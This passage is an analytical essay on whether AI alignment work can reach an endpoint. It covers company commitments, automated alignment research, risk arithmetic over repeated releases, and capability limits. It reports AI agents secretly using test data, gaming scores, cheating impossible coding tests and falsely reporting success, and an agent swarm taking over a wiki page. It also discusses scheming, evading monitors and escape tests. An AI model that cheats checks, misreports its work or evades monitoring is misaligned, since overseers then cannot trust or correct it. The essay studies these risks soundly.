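Kaplan wanted to keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to admitting such evaluators, according to 机器之心. Their checks would supply part of the verification missing from Altman and Brockman's essay, though Kaplan's proposal also depends on companies agreeing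 to it.

Hours before OpenAI published its essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. He acknowledged that he had previously called for a wait of 60 days.

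## Whether a continuous process can have an endpoint

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 could rise over time, so a company that satisfied one would then face the next. OpenAI's conditions for releases and training runs work the same way. A gradual process can still end, though. Health workers eliminated smallpox one country at a time, and they could finish because the disease was a fixed target. If the aim is to make every future AI safe, the target keeps moving as long as developers build more capable ones.

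Believing in continuous progress therefore gave OpenAI no reason to reject the idea of an end state. Altman held both ideas in 2025, and OpenAI kept stating conditions that sound like an endpoint.

### Conditions that sound like a finish

In June 2025, three months after OpenAI rejected working backward from end states, Altman called technological progress "one smooth curve" in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He also recommended there that alignment be solved first and superintelligence then be made cheap and widely available. He defined a solution as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He argued that social media feeds fail this test because they keep people scrolling at the expense of their long-term preferences.

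This is an end state, and it is harder to reach than the one OpenAI set in 2023. Leike had tried to align one AI with one set of human values and left open whose values those should be, but Altman's definition requires an answer. If half a country wants AI to raise output as fast as possible and the other half wants to keep its jobs, someone has to decide which wish a perfectly obedient AI should follow. Altman hoped the world would soon start discussing how to define "collective alignment". He did not explain what evidence would support a guarantee or who would judge it.

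That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) stated the narrower condition that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to "robustly align and control" it. This applies only to deployment, so a company could build a superintelligence and study it in a closed setting before meeting the condition. OpenAI did not specify whether use by its own staff would count as deployment. This omission mattered more by late 2026, when the leading companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

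In April 2026, Altman set the condition that serious problems be "sufficiently solved" before OpenAI went further. This is also a gate, which OpenAI might have to pass repeatedly. He named governments, international agencies and other developers as partners, but did not say whether they would share the decision or only give advice.

| Date | Condition | On what evidence | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
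| June 2025 | A robust guarantee that AI pursues what people collectively want | Not stated | Not stated |
| November 2025 | The ability to align and control superintelligence before deploying it | More technical work, and perhaps shared standards for testing control | Not stated, though OpenAI wanted accountability to public institutions |
| April 2026 | Serious alignment, safety and societal problems "sufficiently solved" | Not stated | OpenAI with its partners, by no set procedure |

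In 2023 OpenAI named the machine learning and safety community as the people it had to convince that it had succeeded. For the three later conditions, it named nobody who could tell it that it had not yet succeeded. These conditions are brief remarks in wide-ranging essays, with no team, budget or date attached. They show that OpenAI's leaders still thought of alignment as something to solve, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI had a plan to finish solving it.

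An endpoint could take at least four forms: a solution to the problem, a handover of alignment research to trustworthy AI, safety progress that reliably outpaces capability, or a lasting limit on capability.

### A solved problem

Alignment would be solved in the full sense if people had a method that keeps AI aligned however capable it becomes, and good reason to believe the method will keep working. In a series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a less demanding definition, in which people have avoided losing control of AI and can get safe help from superintelligent systems. People could meet this definition with one generation of superintelligence without knowing how to align the next.

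Researchers disagree about how close a solution is. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer judged that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

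Dalrymple's lower figure would still be alarming for any other technology. The dispute also shows that OpenAI's 2023 test of convincing the community would be hard to apply, since a company could find respected researchers on either side.

Solving alignment would also leave some of the risk in place. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, points out that training obedient AIs would not guarantee that every AI is obedient. A careless company could skip the method, and a criminal could train a model to do harm on purpose. Measles still kills tens of thousands of people a year, even though an effective vaccine has existed since 1963, because many children never receive it. Even after the research problem was solved, the period of special risk would last until nearly everyone who could build powerful AI used the solution.

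### Handing alignment research to AI

People might not have to solve alignment themselves if they could safely leave the research to AI. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith calls such a milestone an "alignment MVP", borrowing Leike's idea of a minimal viable product. He considers it urgent because alignment may need a lot of work quickly, and human researchers are slow and few.

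OpenAI set new dates for automated research in October 2025. Sam Altman expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

| | Alignment researcher (2023 plan) | AI research intern | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target date | Mostly finished by mid-2026, in Leike's timetable | September 2026 | March 2028 |
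| Field | Alignment | AI research in general | AI research, including alignment |
| Level | Roughly human | Well-defined tasks under human direction | Full automation in the 2025 version, work alongside people in the 2026 versions |
| Next step | Align superintelligence by July 2027 | Build the automated researcher | Keep improving AI and alignment, with no date for solving either |

The newer targets cover AI research in general, so reaching them would also help OpenAI make models more capable. The timetable has also slipped to March 2028, eight months after OpenAI's original deadline for aligning superintelligence.

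OpenAI has also softened the 2028 target. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff. They called automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* noted the retreat from full automation and left open whether the reasons were technical or social.

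If AI did 30% of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 70%, so the research could go at most about 43% faster. Leike wanted AI to do at least 99%. Keeping people involved may well be safer, but it makes the target less of an endpoint, because people would still have to do or judge much of the research.

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

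Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how much its researchers used agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents helpful, but an agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person would.

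OpenAI also reported that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, across several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded those that were uncertain. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI probably did meet the target, since an intern by its definition works under direction and may need help. But OpenAI chose that definition and measured the result itself, and Fortune (2026) attributed the result to the company's own metrics. The target also did not require the intern to be trustworthy. The announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Fortune reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German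 wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose the incident. An unreliable intern can still be useful if someone checks its work, but a hand-over requires people to be able to rely on conclusions they cannot check.

The best evidence that AI could do alignment research comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, which used problems that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents up to 48 hours to work on each of ten failures in small models. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

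The comparison favoured the agents, because they could keep revising their methods while the people could not. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck improved its score. People had chosen the tests that defined success, and when the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 recorded sessions in which monitors caught cheating. Some agents had secretly used test data, and others had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

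Chen and colleagues deliberately left out alignment work that people find hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute concentrated on that work in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They considered a plan in which each AI helps people estimate whether its successor is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. They argued that even if the AI doing the research is not scheming, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

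One reason is that researchers can't directly test whether a very capable AI would cause a disaster if it had the chance. They have to use safer substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. If people consistently misjudge this, an AI trained on their approval will learn the same mistakes. An AI may also make mistakes no person would, such as giving away a test to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test".

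Evidence of safety is also hard to combine. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each concluding that its successor is safe. Like layered safeguards, the papers provide much less assurance if they can all fail for the same reason, such as relying on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share a blind spot, and they can produce more papers than people have time to read.

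Bowkis and colleagues cited errors that current models make on difficult work. When researchers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that the errors will become harder to catch as the work gets harder. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have a related objection, that an AI that learns from people who don't know how to do the research will repeat their bad ideas. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* sums up this objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and then tries to answer it.

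These arguments show that a hand-over could fail without anyone noticing, but not how likely that is. They also suggest that there is no single moment of hand-over to look for. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when an AI is aligned enough to delegate to, which depends on the context as well as on the AI. A company could sensibly let an AI search for methods that reduce flattery while people still decided whether the next model was safe to train. The hand-over would then consist of many separate decisions to delegate, and the last would be the hardest to judge.

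### Safety progress that outpaces capability

The risk period might also end if safety improved faster than capability for long enough. OpenAI's leaders have often asked for less. Altman and Pachocki, for example, wanted the world to be able to slow development so that safety and alignment could "keep pace". Three months later OpenAI wrote that it could not assume safety and alignment would keep pace. Even if they do, each new model may be as dangerous as the last, and the risks accumulate.

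The numbers below are an illustration and do not estimate the risk of any real model. Let p₁ be the chance that the first release causes an irreversible failure, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. If the releases are independent,

chance of at least one failure in n releases = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the risk stays at 1% per release, the total risk over 40 releases is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The table compares this with two ways the risk might fall.

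| Chance of failure at each release | Total after 40 releases | Total after 1,000 | Total if releases never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 33% | More than 99.9% | 100% |
| 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 4.2% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 1%, 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8% and so on | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

When the risk halves with each release, the separate chances add up to 2%, so the total chance of a failure stays just under 2% however many releases there are. The risk in the middle row also falls with every release, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a failure is eventually certain. To avoid this, the risk has to fall fast enough for the chances to have a finite sum.

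The total in the middle row would reach 50% only after about 10³⁰ releases, so for any real decision the 4.2% after 40 releases matters more than the eventual certainty. If five companies each release two major models a year, they will reach 40 releases in four years. A developer needs to know how fast the risk is falling and how many releases are still to come.

A developer cannot work out these chances from its own record. If each release carries a constant 1% risk of disaster, the developer still has a 67% chance of getting through 40 releases without one. Its record would then look the same as that of a developer whose risk had fallen almost to zero.

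The assumption of independence means that a safe release does not change the chance of failure at the next. Suppose instead that every release relies on the same monitoring method, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. Each release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if the method is flawed, and no chance if it is sound. The first release still carries a 1% risk, but the total risk over 40 releases is about 10% instead of 33%. After 40 safe releases, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 10% to about 0.2%. This is the most favourable case for iterative deployment, because a good record is evidence of safety.

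Releases can also depend on each other in more dangerous ways. Flaws might build up from one generation to the next, as in Mowshowitz's game of telephone. Or the monitoring method might stop working once models reach a certain level of ability. Forty safe releases below that level would give little reassurance about the forty-first, which might exceed it.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* gave another reason, besides the difficulty of measuring safety, to expect capability to stay ahead of alignment. Companies can try again after failed capability work, but one bad alignment failure might leave them no second attempt.

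Defence can get ahead in some fields, however. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try and adds almost no work for the defender. Windows on Theory calls this extremely lucky. If the attacker's work had grown only with the square of the defender's, doubling the defender's work would only have quadrupled the attacker's. Nobody yet knows how much reliability a developer gains by using more computing power on alignment. If that relationship were measured and held over several generations of models, it would be the most direct evidence that safety was outpacing capability.

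### A lasting limit on capability

If every developer stopped for good at a level of AI that people can control, there would be a final, most capable system to make safe. OpenAI has not proposed this, since it intends to loosen its limits. But according to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should make the same commitment. A company that kept this commitment would stop permanently if nobody ever found a way for humanity to stay in control.

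People would also have to keep enforcing a permanent limit, just as countries that have eliminated a disease have to keep watching for its return. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone broke the limit and built an uncontrollable system, the chance of this happening within 40 years would again be 33%. The yearly chance might rise, because better chips and training methods would make a forbidden system cheaper to build.

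Restricting some AI models can shift computing power to others. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August 2026, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. Other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that discussions of the pace of AI should cover what companies do with the computing power a new rule frees. The shift may have been harmless, since the work moved to less dangerous models. Under a permanent limit, though, companies could spend years applying their spare computing power to whatever the limit did not cover.

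### Managing the risk without ending it

People live with many dangerous technologies that nobody made completely safe. LeCun made this point about turbojets and cars in 2023, and it also applies to medicine. Regulators approve drugs on limited evidence and then watch for side effects. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after launching it, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had added seat belts, driving licences, crash tests and better roads. In 2025 OpenAI described cybersecurity similarly, as a field that never eliminated risk but "reduced it to a level society could live with". Windows on Theory adds that each generation of iPhone has been more secure than the last, and that even governments now find it difficult to break into one.

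Regulators would never have approved an aircraft if they had waited for a final proof of safety, which is a strong argument against treating the lack of an endpoint as a failure.

But these fields improved by learning from accidents that left people able to correct their mistakes. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and engineers fix the other aircraft. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks this kind of safe feedback, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error. If people permanently lost control of that AI, they might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it.

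Most AI failures so far have been reversible, including the breaches of 2026, and OpenAI changed its safeguards because of them. The disagreement is mainly about whether reversible failures will keep happening before any irreversible one, and resemble it closely enough to help people prevent it. Aviation gets this kind of warning because pilots report many near misses for every collision, but a model that waited until it could not be stopped might give none.

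The two sides would accept different evidence that the period of special risk was over. Someone who sees AI safety as permanent management could be satisfied if several generations of more capable models had ever fewer serious incidents, outsiders had checked the count, and insurers were willing to cover the remaining losses. Someone worried about irreversible loss would want more, because the record could look just as good right before the first irreversible failure. They would want a reason to expect safety beyond the range that anyone had tested, such as a theory that had correctly predicted how several new models would behave, or a limit that outsiders enforced.

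Both sides might give weight to evidence that people can recover from a failure. For example, an outside team could release a deliberately misaligned copy of a frontier model in an isolated replica of a company's network and see whether defenders using weaker, trusted models could find it and shut it down. If defenders kept succeeding as the models became stronger, the failure that one side fears would look more like the kind the other side knows how to manage. Someone would still have to judge how closely the replica resembled the real world, and whether the model had tried as hard to escape as it would outside.
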